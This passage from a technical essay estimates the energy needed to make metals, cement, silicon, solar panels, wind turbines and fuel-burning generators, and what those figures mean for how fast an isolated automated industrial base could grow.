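Philibert and Arndt think that better technology will cancel out this increase. They note that copper took 70 GJ per tonne in 1930, when the average grade was 1.7%, and almost the same in 2010, when it was 0.7%. They also cite the Aitik mine in Sweden, which works ore of about 0.25% and has some of the industry's best results on emissions. But part of the historical gain came from a switch to open-pit mines, which can happen only once, and from more efficient power stations, which reduce primary energy use but not the electricity a mine uses. Rötzer and Schmidt find that the direct energy use of crushing, grinding and flotation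 has changed little since the 1930s, and their total rose by 30% between the 1970s and 2010. For an isolated base that counts the electricity it uses, better technology should therefore offset less of the increase than the historical record suggests.

A fast-growing base would also reach poor ore much sooner. Philibert and Arndt assume in their forecast that copper demand doubles by 2050 and that the average grade falls to 0.53%. World reserves, the ore that mines could work profitably now, hold about 1 billion tonnes of copper, and mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2023. If output doubled every year from that level, reserves would last about five years. Adding all known and estimated resources, about 5 billion tonnes, would extend that to just over seven years.

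Copper production is easier to electrify than production of the other materials because grinding, flotation and refining already run on electricity. The 29 GJ of primary energy for crushing, grinding and flotation equals about 3 MWh of delivered electricity, at 2.7 units of primary energy per unit of electricity. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* gives another 1.4 MWh for smelting and refining, and about 4 GJ of gas and coke. Most of the remaining fuel is diesel for trucks and diggers. Electric vehicles need less than half as much energy as diesel ones, so an all-electric copper industry would use roughly 30 GJ of electricity per tonne at an ore grade of 0.7%. These vehicles are past the trial stage. The mining company Fortescue has ordered 360 autonomous battery-electric haul trucks, according to Philibert and Arndt.

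Aluminium can replace copper in most large cables. It conducts 61% as well for the same cross-section but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable of equal conductance has a little over half the mass. Making a tonne of aluminium with electricity alone takes about 80 GJ, so the aluminium needed to replace a tonne of copper takes about 44 GJ. Making a tonne of copper takes more energy than this once the ore grade falls below about 0.4%. Copper would still be better in motors and other places where space is tight.

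### Cement

Cement is the powder that binds sand and gravel into concrete. A cement plant grinds limestone with clay, heats the mixture in a rotating kiln until it forms hard lumps called clinker, and grinds the clinker with gypsum and other minerals. Most cement is about three-quarters clinker. A modern kiln uses about 3.5 GJ of heat per tonne of clinker, or 2.6 GJ per tonne of cement. Grinding and other machinery use about 0.1 MWh (0.4 GJ) of electricity per tonne of cement. The total is close to 3 GJ per tonne, and nearly 90% of it is heat for the kiln.

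The thermodynamic minimum is only about 1 GJ per tonne of clinker, because limestone does not have to give up oxygen to become a metal. It has to give up carbon dioxide:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

Limestone is usually broken down with heat. The reaction transfers no electrons, so a current cannot drive it directly as it does in a smelting cell, where electrons turn aluminium oxide into metal. At normal pressure, the carbon dioxide escapes only at around 900 °C, and the reaction absorbs a large amount of heat. The lime then combines with silica from the clay, which happens fast enough only at about 1,450 °C, when part of the mixture has melted. This step releases some heat. The net heat requirement is about 1.75 GJ per tonne of clinker, half of what kilns use. The rest evaporates moisture in the raw material or is lost in the exhaust gas, in the hot clinker and through the kiln's outer shell.

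Since the fuel only has to supply heat, any sufficiently hot source can replace it. Companies have tested electric heating elements and plasma torches, which heat gas with an electric arc, but in 2025 and 2026 electrically heated cement-making was still at the pilot stage. The main problem is delivering so much heat evenly to a moving bed of hot powder. The American company Sublime Systems instead uses an electrolyser to make acid and alkali, which extract calcium from minerals without a kiln. That process is also at pilot scale.

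Cement-makers often replace part of the clinker with slag from blast furnaces or ash from coal power stations. An all-electric base would have neither, but it could use ground limestone and heated clay instead. Without these substitutes, a cement of 95% clinker would take about 3.7 GJ per tonne.

### The four materials compared

Making materials with electricity instead of fuel lengthens a generator's energy payback time much less for metals than for cement. Counting each unit of electricity as 2.7 units of primary energy, a tonne of blast furnace steel takes about 29 GJ of primary energy. A tonne of hydrogen-based steel takes 13 GJ of electricity, which is equivalent to 35 GJ of primary energy, or 1.2 times as much. The ratio is also about 1.2 for copper and 1.3 for aluminium, but 2.3 for cement. The rule that payback times double or triple when counted in delivered electricity therefore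 overstates the increase for a generator if most of the energy used to build it goes into metal. These ratios assume that the electrified processes work as well at full scale as their chemistry and early trials suggest.

The table gives rounded values in GJ per tonne, counting electricity as delivered. The steel values are for blast furnaces today and for production with hydrogen in the all-electric case. The fuel for aluminium includes the carbon in the anodes, and the copper values assume an ore grade of 0.7%.

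| Material | Minimum | Fuel today | Electricity today | All-electric total | State of the electric route, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6.6 | 21 | 3 | 13 | Pilots, with some larger plants in development |
| Aluminium | 29 | 28 | 50 | 80 | Inert anodes and low-emission refining not yet standard |
| Copper | Below 0 | 25 | 16 | 30 | Mostly electric already, with large orders for electric trucks |
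| Cement | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3 | Pilots |

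## Silicon and the payback time of solar power

Producing silicon takes far more energy per tonne than producing steel, aluminium or copper. A tonne of silicon crystal ready for sawing takes about 285 GJ of electricity, compared with about 80 GJ for a tonne of all-electric aluminium. Solar panels can still generate as much energy as was used to make them in about a year, because they need so little silicon. Manufacturers used about 16 grams of silicon per watt of rated output in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), so a 450-watt panel now needs less than a kilogram.

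Much of the public data on how factories make panels is in IEA PVPS's *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), which lists the materials and energy used in each step. For current silicon panels, it draws on assessments that manufacturers commissioned to compete in French solar tenders. The assessments cover 83 factories, 82 of them in China, with 29% of the world's capacity for making pure silicon but only 7% of its capacity for making cells. The tenders reward low-carbon panels, so the sample may lean towards efficient factories.

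### From quartz to pure silicon

Quartz is silicon dioxide. An electric arc furnace heats it with carbon, which takes the oxygen:

SiO₂ + 2 C → Si + 2 CO

Liquid silicon, 98 to 99% pure, collects at the bottom of the furnace. Splitting quartz takes at least 30 MJ per kilogram of silicon, about as much as splitting aluminium oxide takes per kilogram of aluminium. According to IEA PVPS, production uses 12 kWh (43 MJ) of electricity per kilogram, plus coke, charcoal and other carbon with a heat content of roughly 50 MJ. Electric heating cannot replace this carbon, because the reaction consumes it. A base without coal or oil would have to make charcoal or recover carbon from the furnace gas.

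Silicon from the arc furnace is pure enough for alloys but not for solar cells, where traces of iron or boron spoil the electrical behaviour. Factories therefore turn the silicon into a gas, purify the gas, and turn it back into solid silicon, called polysilicon.

Most producers of pure silicon use the Siemens process. Silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride to form trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C, and distillation removes the impurities. The vapour then flows over thin silicon rods that an electric current heats to 1,050–1,150 °C, and pure silicon builds up on them. This takes 52.7 kWh of electricity and 21 MJ of heat per kilogram, more than any other step, largely because the glowing rods lose heat to the vessel's cooled walls for days.

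The alternative is a fluidised bed reactor, in which silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, blows upwards through a bed of silicon grains. Silane breaks down at only 600 to 700 °C and leaves its silicon on the grains. The inventory gives 10.8 kWh of electricity and 24 MJ of heat per kilogram of product. The electricity figure somewhat understates the energy needed, because it excludes the energy for making the 0.84 kg of silicon tetrachloride that the reactor also uses per kilogram.

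Fluidised beds supplied only about 10% of the world's polysilicon in 2024. GCL Technology is the only large producer still using them, since REC Silicon closed its American plant in early 2025. Manufacturers with cheap grid power can afford the Siemens process, which uses more electricity, but there is a stronger reason to choose the fluidised bed for a base meant to grow quickly on its own electricity.

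### From pure silicon to a panel

Solar cells work best when their silicon is a single crystal. The Czochralski process grows one by melting polysilicon in a quartz crucible at over 1,400 °C, dipping a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly drawing it upwards. Heating and melting the silicon takes less than 1 kWh per kilogram, but keeping the furnace hot while the crystal grows raises the total to 13.5 kWh, according to Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*. Many factories now refill the crucible between crystals, which saves energy and time.

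Machines then trim the round crystal into a nearly square block. The offcuts are still pure, so they can go back into the melt after crushing and cleaning. This preparation takes about 0.26 kWh per kilogram. Factories reuse more of the offcuts than in 2020, according to pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments*. This is partly because most cells now contain phosphorus instead of boron or gallium, which makes it easier to control the electrical properties of a crystal grown from scrap.

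Diamond-coated wires slice the block into wafers about 130 micrometres thick, roughly the thickness of heavy paper. Each cut turns 50 micrometres of silicon into dust, so sawing wastes 28% of the block. The dust picks up impurities, and manufacturers return very little of it to the furnace. Sawing takes 2.7 kWh per square metre.

To turn a wafer into a cell, a factory etches the surface to reduce reflection, adds layers that separate positive from negative charge, and prints metal contacts. For the leading design, TOPCon, this takes 16.6 to 19.9 kWh per square metre, depending on how the factory deposits one of the silicon layers, according to Stucki (2026) in *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*. The 2023 data update gave only 9.7 kWh. The higher figures come from a cost study of factories in 2018, not from the 83 assessments, so they don't show that cell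 factories now use more energy.

Finally, the panel factory connects the cells, seals them in plastic between two sheets of glass, and adds a frame. Assembly takes 3.6 kWh per square metre.

The table converts these figures to watt-hours (Wh) of electricity per watt of panel, assuming 2 grams of polysilicon per watt and 232 watts per square metre. The values for crystals, sawing and assembly come from the 2023 update.

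| Step | Electricity | Wh per watt of panel |
|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | 12 kWh/kg | 26 |
| Siemens process | 52.7 kWh/kg | 105 |
| Crystal pulling | 13.5 kWh/kg | 27 |
| Wafer sawing | 2.7 kWh/m² | 12 |
| Cell | 16.6–19.9 kWh/m² | 72–86 |
| Panel assembly | 3.6 kWh/m² | 16 |

### How much of the payback time is silicon

The first three steps take 158 Wh of electricity per watt. IEA PVPS puts the world average output at 1,300 kWh a year per kilowatt of panels, or 1.3 kWh per watt. A panel therefore produces as much electricity as its silicon took in

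0.158 ÷ 1.3 = 0.12 years, or 44 days

Adding the heat and the furnace carbon, with each joule counted the same as a joule of electricity, raises this payback time to about eight weeks. If a fluidised bed replaces the Siemens process, the payback time for the electricity alone is about three weeks.

At 16 grams per watt, the same calculation gives almost a year for silicon alone. The true figure for 2004 was higher, because factories then also used more electricity per kilogram. Silicon used to be the largest part of the payback time, but thinner wafers, finer saws and more efficient cells have removed most of its contribution.

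All six steps together take about 265 Wh per watt, or two and a half months of output. The rest of the payback time comes mostly from other materials. The 2023 update gives figures for a complete rooftop system with a payback time of 1.0 year. The factories that made its silicon, cells and panels used about 277 kWh of electricity per kilowatt of capacity, and the system produced 976 kWh per kilowatt a year, so these steps accounted for about 28% of the payback time. The remainder covers glass, aluminium, plastics, mounting, the inverter, fuel, chemicals and transport.

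A square metre of glass-glass panel has almost 10 kg of glass and a frame of about 1.1 kg. If the glass takes roughly 10 MJ per kilogram and the frame is new aluminium made with electricity, making both takes about 51 kWh per square metre of panel, not much less than the 61 kWh for all six steps in the table. A steel frame two and a half times as heavy would take less than half as much energy to make as the aluminium one. Lighter glass and frames that take less energy to make may now shorten a base's payback time as much as better silicon would.

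### Payback times by location

Solar power systems pay back the energy used to make them in about one year, depending on location, according to Philipps and Warmuth (2026) in *Photovoltaics Report*. Fraunhofer ISE puts the payback time for systems made in Europe at about 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south. For rooftop systems with an older type of cell made in China, the range across Europe is 1.0 to 1.3 years. The difference is largely because China's grid uses more primary energy per unit of electricity, so manufacturing in Europe typically shortens the payback time by 9.5%.

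Stucki and colleagues also find a payback time of 1.0 year for single-crystal silicon panels in moderate European sunlight. For cadmium telluride panels they find 0.8 years, even though these are less efficient. The manufacturer deposits a thin film of semiconductor directly on glass, which avoids making polysilicon, growing crystals and sawing them into wafers.

An isolated base can shorten its solar payback time by choosing a sunny site. IEA PVPS gives average yearly outputs for ground-mounted systems of 1,808 kWh per kilowatt in South Africa, 1,541 in the United States, 978 in Germany and 810 in Norway, against a world average of 1,335. These are national averages, and the best sites produce more. If a system's payback time were exactly one year at the world average, it would be about nine months in South Africa and almost 20 months in Norway. The maximum growth rate with the same panels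 would therefore be more than twice as high in South Africa as in Norway.

Fraunhofer ISE calculates that payback times also fell over 24 years, by 12.8% each time the total number of panels ever made doubled. If that continued, ten more doublings would cut the payback time to about a quarter. But much of the past gain came from using less silicon, and at only 2 grams per watt there is little left to save. Further gains would have to come from savings in glass, frames and mounting, and from higher efficiency.

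Current systems may already have a payback time of less than one year. In the 2026 data, the greenhouse gas emissions of rooftop solar are 19.7 grams per kWh, 45% below the 2023 figure. Energy use has probably fallen too, but by less than 45%, because the newer calculation also assumes a larger system and uses a different database for materials and electricity.

### Why other figures are longer

A review described in Uppsala University's *Life Cycle Assessment of PV Systems* (2026) found that methods for assessing solar power still differ between regions. Some studies report longer payback times because their sites get less sunlight, and others because they use old data. The 2020 edition of IEA PVPS's *Life Cycle Inventories and Life Cycle Assessments of Photovoltaic Systems* described silicon panels as of 2018, with some factory data from 2011. Studies that used it were therefore based on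 panels with more silicon and lower efficiency than newer ones.

Counting a solar panel's output as delivered electricity instead of primary energy often has a large effect on its energy payback time. Fraunhofer ISE assumes a grid efficiency of 35% when it converts electricity to primary energy, so a payback time of one year becomes 2.9 years if the output is counted as electricity.

For an isolated base, the answer lies between the two. Suppose that 28% of the primary energy goes into electricity for the silicon, cell and panel steps, a third goes into metals, and the remaining 39% is fuel that the base must replace joule for joule. The electricity counts once, the metals about 1.25 times because of the extra energy for making them without fuel, and the fuel 2.9 times:

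0.28 × 1 + 0.33 × 1.25 + 0.39 × 2.9 ≈ 1.8

The payback time in delivered electricity would then be about 1.8 times the published figure. The share for metals is a rough assumption, but other plausible values give similar results.

The payback time can also be longer when the inventory includes the construction of the factories, which most inventories do not fully cover. *Photovoltaic Manufacturing Factories and Industrial Site Environmental Impact Assessment* (Brailovsky, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) fills this gap by modelling a complete site that makes 5 gigawatts of panels a year, and the 2026 inventory uses this work.

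The missing energy for building polysilicon plants seems small. The inventory lists 5.6 grams of machinery per kilogram of polysilicon made by the Siemens process. If machinery takes 100 MJ per kilogram to make and lasts 20 years, it takes the plant about three weeks to use as much energy as went into making its machines. Buildings would add to this, but polysilicon plants seem unlikely to slow growth much.

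### Binder's estimate from national accounts

Binder calculates a payback time of roughly 1.6 years from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The method divides the price of a solar farm among its suppliers, then traces their purchases back to the energy used to produce them. It therefore includes items that factory inventories tend to miss, such as repairs, engineering and offices.

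The method is less precise about the product itself. US tables place solar cells in the same industry as computer chips, so they have no separate figure for the energy used per dollar of cells. A panel that costs more in the United States can also appear to need more energy, even if the factory used the same amount.

Most of the gap between Binder's 1.6 years and Fraunhofer ISE's figure of about one year could come from how each counts energy. Fraunhofer ISE's standard assumptions for comparing studies imply an output of about 1,250 kWh a year per kilowatt. A system with a one-year payback time under those assumptions would have a payback time of 0.8 years at the average American solar farm. Multiplying by 1.8, to count delivered electricity instead of primary energy, gives about 1.5 years, close to Binder's result. If we instead compare his 1.6 years directly with the 0.8 years in primary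 energy, the wider boundary has doubled the energy investment. Either way, about 1.6 years is a reasonable starting point for a base that uses today's technology at a fairly sunny site.

### The dispute over wider boundaries

In the 2010s, several critics argued that solar power returned little energy, or even lost it, once the analysis included everything a solar installation requires. In *Energy intensities, EROIs, and energy payback times of electricity generating power plants*, Daniel Weissbach and colleagues (2013) calculated an EROI of 3.9 for solar power in Germany without storage, and a lower one with storage. Over a 25-year life, an EROI of 3.9 means a payback time of more than six years. Marco Raugei, an energy analyst, replied that the paper mixed different ways of counting energy.

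In *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems in regions of moderate insolation* (2016), Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk estimated that a square metre of panel in Switzerland would produce 2,203 kWh over 25 years but require 2,664 kWh, an EROI of about 0.8. By that estimate, a solar-powered base could not produce enough energy to maintain itself.

Their total included 1,300 kWh for making and installing the system, 505 for labour, 420 for capital, 349 for storage and grid integration, and 90 for faulty equipment. The argument for counting labour and capital is that workers and investors spend their income on goods that take energy to make. Leaving out storage raises the EROI only to 0.95, so the result depends much more on the other items.

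In 2017, Raugei and more than 20 co-authors objected that Ferroni and Hopkirk had used outdated data, counted some energy twice, and used a wide boundary for solar power but a narrow one for the nuclear power they compared it with. Raugei's group estimated that solar power in Switzerland had an EROI of roughly 7 to 10, depending on the boundary.

The double counting arises when an analyst converts money into energy. The price of a panel already includes the factory's electricity bill. If the analyst counts that electricity directly and then multiplies the project's costs by the national average energy use per franc, some of the electricity can be counted twice. Labour and capital may still require energy, but this is a poor way to measure it.

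Newer inventories settle the question of manufacturing energy. The one-year payback in the 2023 update implies that the whole system takes about 204 kWh of electricity, or its equivalent, per square metre, less than a sixth of the 1,300 kWh. Each square metre also produces about 204 kWh a year, more than twice what Ferroni and Hopkirk assumed. Even with their energy allowances for labour, capital and faulty equipment unchanged, the EROI over 25 years is 4.2. Rolf Frischknecht, a co-author of the 2017 reply, also worked on the inventories, so they are not wholly independent of the dispute, but a French certification body checked the factory data behind the 2026 edition.

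These inventories do not settle which energy inputs should be counted for an automated base. With all the inputs that the critics Ferroni and Hopkirk add, the payback time would still be about six years, which would allow only slow growth. But an automated base would not have to support workers' households. Binder's figure comes from a standard input-output calculation, which includes purchases between industries but excludes household consumption. It suggests that those purchases add far less energy than the inputs Ferroni and Hopkirk add. The energy use of the base's robots and computers therefore matters more to the growth rate than the remaining dispute over what to count.

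### Supplies for an isolated panel factory

Some materials, such as the quartz crucibles used for crystal pulling, barely affect the payback time, but a shortage of them could stop production. Molten silicon slowly dissolves the quartz, so a crucible lasts only a few hundred hours, and any impurities in its inner layer end up in the crystal. Much of the natural quartz pure enough for that layer comes from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. An isolated plant could make synthetic quartz from silicon tetrachloride, a by-product of the Siemens process, but this takes more energy and equipment.

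Silver is the main constraint among the metals. The printed contacts contain about 2 grams of silver per square metre of panel, or roughly 10 tonnes per gigawatt. At that rate, the roughly 703 gigawatts of panels produced worldwide in 2024 would take about 7,000 tonnes. If panel production doubled twice, it would need more silver than the roughly 25,000 tonnes the world's mines produce each year. Fraunhofer ISE lists copper and aluminium as substitutes, and a fast-growing industrial base would have to adopt one of them early.

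Cell-making also uses many chemicals. For each square metre, Stucki lists about 240 grams of hydrogen fluoride, 300 to 370 grams of hydrogen peroxide, 700 to 780 grams of nitrogen and 5 to 7 grams of silane, along with ammonia, oxygen and small amounts of boron and phosphorus compounds. A base could take nitrogen and oxygen from the air and make silane from its own silicon. A gigawatt of panels takes about 1,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, which normally comes from the mineral fluorspar. Fraunhofer ISE's simulated factory recovers fluorspar from its waste, which would reduce the need for new ore.

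IEA PVPS notes that its inventory uses data for technical-grade chemicals and gases, although solar factories need much purer ones. The published energy figures therefore leave out some of the energy for purification. Wafer saws also need diamond-coated wire, and panels need about a kilogram of sealing plastic per square metre. A base without oil would have to make this plastic from biomass or carbon dioxide.

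Cadmium telluride panels avoid the crucibles and the silicon chemistry, and the panel Binder proposes for fast replication also uses a thin film. But tellurium is mainly a by-product of copper refining, and world output is only about 1,000 tonnes a year. At 40 to 60 tonnes per gigawatt, this output is enough for roughly 15 to 25 gigawatts of panels a year, a few percent of what silicon factories already make.

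## Wind turbines and fuel-burning generators

A wind farm at a good site takes less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it, which is faster than most solar farms. Gas turbines, diesel engines and coal plants take days or weeks to generate the energy used to make their metal, but they produce nothing without a working supply of fuel.

### Energy in a wind turbine

Martinez Aguado and Garrett (2025), in *Life Cycle Assessment of electricity production*, give one of the most detailed public accounts of a current turbine. Both work for Vestas, the Danish company that makes it. An outside reviewer approved their method but did not check the individual datasets. Their example is an American wind farm of 22 turbines. Each turbine is rated at 4.5 megawatts (MW) and has blades about 80 metres long and a 98-metre steel tower.

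Concrete makes up 71% of the farm's mass, but the foundations account for only 9% of the fossil and nuclear energy used over the farm's life. The tower accounts for 28%. The blades account for 20%, because glass fibre and resin take far more energy per tonne to make than concrete. The nacelle, the housing behind the blades that holds the generator, accounts for 11%. The site cables and the hub that joins the blades account for 7% each. Vestas's own factories use less than 1%, so nearly all the energy goes into materials and parts that the company buys.

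Using the all-electric figures given earlier, making the steel, aluminium, copper and cement for the whole farm would take about 180 terajoules, or six weeks of its output. This assumes that cement is a seventh of the concrete. Blades, electronics, shaping and transport would take more energy.

Magnets have little effect on the energy total. The 22 turbines contain only 2 tonnes of them, because a gearbox lets each generator spin fast. A direct-drive turbine has no gearbox, so its generator turns as slowly as the blades and typically needs around 600 kg of magnets per megawatt. The strongest magnets contain neodymium and often dysprosium, a rare metal that comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Kratzenberg and colleagues point out that generators can work without neodymium but are about 4% less efficient. That figure comes from electric car motors, so it is only a rough guide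 to turbines. Still, a base short of magnets could build wind farms.

### Payback times and the choice of site

Martinez Aguado and Garrett calculate an energy payback time of 6.1 months, or two to three months if the output is counted as primary energy. Both figures include a credit of about 25% for metal recycled when the wind farm closes. A growing base would have to wait 20 years for that metal. Without the credit, the payback time rises from 6.1 months to about eight.

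The eight-month payback time is still based on primary energy input and electricity output. If metals take 60% of the energy input, other fuel use 25% and other electricity use 15%, the method used earlier for solar panels gives a payback time of about five months in delivered electricity. These shares are rough, but metal, mostly steel, clearly makes up most of the turbine.

Peer-reviewed work gives similar results. *Developing onshore wind farms in Aotearoa New Zealand* uses construction records from a 176 MW farm with direct-drive magnet generators and finds a payback time of 0.4 to 0.5 years. The records show that earlier studies overestimated the work on roads and foundations and underestimated transport. *Life cycle energy analysis and ecological impact of wind turbines*, a short review by Goray (2023), gives a wider range of 6 to 16 months, with about 7 months for 2 MW onshore turbines.

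Much of the spread comes from differences in wind speed. The power in moving air rises with the cube of its speed, so a 20% faster wind carries 73% more power, although a turbine's output stops rising once it reaches its rated level. At the excellent site in Vestas's example, each turbine produces 22,032 megawatt-hours a year, a capacity factor of 56%. The study's figures for material per kilowatt-hour imply a capacity factor of about 50% for power delivered to the grid.

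*WindTrace* (Sierra-Montoya, Muñoz-Liesa and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed model of onshore turbines, gives a European capacity factor of 24% and tests an increase to 35%. The table shows payback times for the Vestas farm at both capacity factors, with the same hardware and no recycling credit.

| Capacity factor | Primary energy in, electricity out | Delivered electricity (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
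| 50% | 8 months | 5 months |
| 35% | 12 months | 7 months |
| 24% | 17 months | 10 months |

Emissions data can be used to check the manufacturer's figures. Vestas's farm emits 5.1 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, while ZHAW's *From Turbine to Grid*, a set of inventories from a Swiss university, gives a European average of 14.9. Removing the recycling credit and lowering the capacity factor to 24% raises the Vestas figure to about 15. The two figures then match partly by luck, since the European average includes offshore farms. But most of the original gap seems to come from the site and the credit, and there is no sign that Vestas has left out much of the material.

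Larger turbines perform better because they sweep more air and reach faster wind. Sierra-Montoya and colleagues found that moving from a 700 kW turbine on a 60-metre tower to a 4.5 MW turbine on a 100-metre tower cut climate impact by 38%. They did not measure payback time, but it should follow a similar pattern, since materials account for most of both the climate impact and the payback time. Their material data come mainly from Vestas reports, so the result is not independent of those reports.

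Studies disagree about whether wind farms recover the energy used to build them sooner at sea than on land. *Life cycle assessment of wind farm*, a peer-reviewed 2025 review by Das and Nandi, concludes that they do because the wind is stronger at sea, while Goray reports the opposite. Offshore farms need heavier foundations and ships to install them, so the answer depends on how much stronger the wind is at a given site. An isolated base would probably build its first turbines on land, where it would not need ships.

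### What limits the expansion of wind power

The windiest places often have no transmission line, and Kratzenberg and colleagues note that a single early project usually can't afford one. An automated base could avoid needing one by putting its smelters next to the turbines, but it would still need a lot of land. A very large wind farm yields only about one watt per square metre, because each row of turbines slows the air for the next. Supplying the world's present electricity use, which averages roughly 3.5 terawatts, would take an area slightly larger than India. A solar farm yields around ten times as much per square metre. A base that started small could still double many times on wind alone, but each doubling would push it towards poorer sites and longer payback times.

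Large castings are a problem much earlier. Each Vestas turbine contains about 74 tonnes of cast iron, mostly in a few thick pieces such as the hub. A foundry pours these into sand moulds, where they can take days or weeks to cool, and then needs machine tools big enough to finish them. Few foundries can make such large pieces, and a base that doubled its wind power every year would have to double that foundry capacity too. The total tonnage is modest. At the same rate per megawatt, the 117 gigawatts of wind power that Das and Nandi report for 2023 would take 1.9 million tonnes, about a thousandth of the world's steel output.

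Smaller turbines avoid the largest castings. If energy use varies with turbine size as climate impact does, a 700-kilowatt turbine takes about 1.6 times as much energy per unit of output as a larger one, which would lengthen an energy payback time of five months to eight. That could well be a good trade for a base with no heavy foundry.

### Why fuel burners repay their metal quickly

A fuel-burning generator converts a lot of energy in a small space. In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air into a chamber where gas burns, and the hot exhaust spins the blades that drive the generator. A large gas turbine and its generator weigh about 2 kg per kilowatt of rated output, compared with 109 kg for the Vestas turbine without its foundation.

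Suppose the machine takes 200 MJ per kilogram to make, a generous allowance for its nickel alloys and precise machining. Running at 85% of its rated power, it produces that much electricity in less than a week. A diesel generator that weighs 15 kg per kilowatt and takes 100 MJ per kilogram to make needs about three weeks to produce as much energy as went into making it.

These figures leave out the fuel supply. A wind turbine needs no fuel, so its embodied energy covers almost everything it needs. A gas turbine also needs wells, processing plants, pipelines and compressors, and a diesel engine needs an oil field and a refinery. Output from a typical shale gas well falls by more than half in its first year, so maintaining the gas supply requires continual drilling.

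A one-gigawatt coal plant running at 85% of its rating produces 26.8 petajoules (PJ) of electricity a year. It contains roughly 50,000 tonnes of steel and 160,000 tonnes of concrete. If a fifth of the steel is machinery that takes 100 MJ per kilogram to make, and the rest takes 20 MJ per kilogram including shaping, the plant takes about 1.9 PJ to build. Not counting its fuel supply, it generates that much electricity in 25 days.

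In the IEA PVPS example described earlier, each kilogram of coal takes 2.4 MJ, nearly all of it for the fuel supply, and yields 8.4 MJ of electricity. Supplying the fuel therefore takes about 29% of the output, leaving 19.1 PJ a year. The base also has to build the mine, wagons and track. If these take as much energy as the power plant, the payback time is

(1.9 + 1.9) ÷ 19.1 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks

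The energy for the mine and railway is a guess, but the result would stay under six months even if that energy were four times as large. The 2.4 MJ is primary energy, so electric diggers and trains might lower the 29%.

Including the fuel supply changes a coal plant's EROI far more than its energy payback time. Over a 40-year life, the EROI is over 500 if only the energy to build the plant is counted, but IEA PVPS gives 3.5 with the fuel supply included. Coal still has a shorter payback time than solar power, but coal plants take years to build. An average lag of one year raises the shortest possible doubling time for this plant and its mine from seven weeks to about six months.

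Fuel supply is part of energy closure. A base with a hundred coal plants but no way to make mining machinery has enough power only until its existing machinery wears out. A coal plant can run through a short supply interruption on a few weeks of coal stored on site, but a gas plant without local storage shuts down soon after its pipeline stops delivering.

### The wait for gas turbines

Buyers who ordered large gas turbines in 2025 and 2026 could generally expect delivery around 2029 to 2031. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of these machines. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026.

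Most of this wait is time in a queue, which differs from the lag in the growth equation because no energy goes into a turbine until work on it begins. A base with its own turbine factory would skip the queue, but it would have to make the most difficult parts itself, above all the blades in the hottest section. These are hollow castings, often grown as single crystals of nickel alloy, that work in gas hotter than the metal's melting point. Only a few suppliers can make them.

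Diesel engines and small gas turbines have shorter delivery times than large gas turbines. Coal plants use steam turbines, which run at much lower temperatures and are easier to build. These are better choices than large gas turbines for a base that has to make its own generators, even though they weigh more.

### How long the fuel would last

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder claims that quadrupling today's capital stock would largely exhaust the world's oil. He starts from 1,572 billion barrels extracted so far and 1,500 billion still recoverable. He attributes about a third of past use, some 500 billion barrels, to building the factories, machines and structures that exist today. Building three more sets of the same size would take the remaining 1,500 billion barrels.

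That sum leaves out the oil an economy burns in ordinary use while it builds. Binder includes this oil in his appendix and estimates that each added capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. At that rate, the oil would run out when the economy was about 2.5 to 3 times its present size, though Binder summarizes the limit as about twice. Oil shale might add another 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels, but producing it would take much more energy and equipment.

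The estimate of 500 billion barrels is the weak point. Binder derives it from investment's share of world spending, adjusted for the higher energy use of industries that produce capital goods. It therefore measures how much oil the economy has used while investing, which can be far more than construction needs. That much oil holds about 3,000 exajoules, or 3 trillion gigajoules (GJ). At the blast furnace route's 24 GJ per tonne, this is enough to make about 125 billion tonnes of steel, over three times a stock equal to 20 years of present output. Most steel is also made using coal, not oil. The claim holds for an economy that keeps using oil as today's does, but it is not a physical limit on building factories. An industrial base that ran electric trucks and used oil only for plastics and chemicals could grow well beyond fourfold.

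Binder expects gas to last longer, until the economy is eight to ten times its present size, and sees no geological limit on coal at any plausible size. Exponential growth in extraction narrows the difference in how long the fuels last. The table is based on his resource estimates and the assumption that extraction starts at about today's rate and doubles every year.

| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Time to exhaustion |
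|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,572 billion barrels | 1,500 billion barrels | 5 years |
| Natural gas | 150 trillion m³ | 790 trillion m³ | 7 years |
| Coal | 400 billion tonnes | 9,600 billion tonnes | 9 to 10 years |

At today's rate of use, coal would last about 26 times as long as oil, but if use doubled every year, it would last less than five years longer. Much of the coal also lies deep. Binder estimates that mining at 1,000 metres costs roughly twice as much as at 200 metres, and that coal mines would need four times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times the present size.

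Emissions would become a problem long before the coal ran out. Burning the proven reserves of 1,055 billion tonnes would release roughly 2,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the usual estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, that would add almost 1 °C of warming. The total recoverable coal is nine times larger than the proven reserves. Warming would limit coal use only if people enforced a limit, since a hotter climate would barely affect the power plants.

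### Fuel for the start, wind as a supplement

Fuel is most useful at the start, especially where a power plant and its gas or coal supply already exist. The base then has electricity for building other generators without first using energy to build a power plant. If a gas plant's output for a full year went into building wind farms at excellent sites, where the energy payback time is five months, the farms would produce 2.4 times as much electricity each year as the plant. At average European sites, they would produce 1.2 times as much. Solar farms with a payback time of 1.6 years would produce about 0.6 times as much. These figures leave out lag, storage and the energy needed for new factories, but they suggest that a base with access to good wind should build wind farms early.

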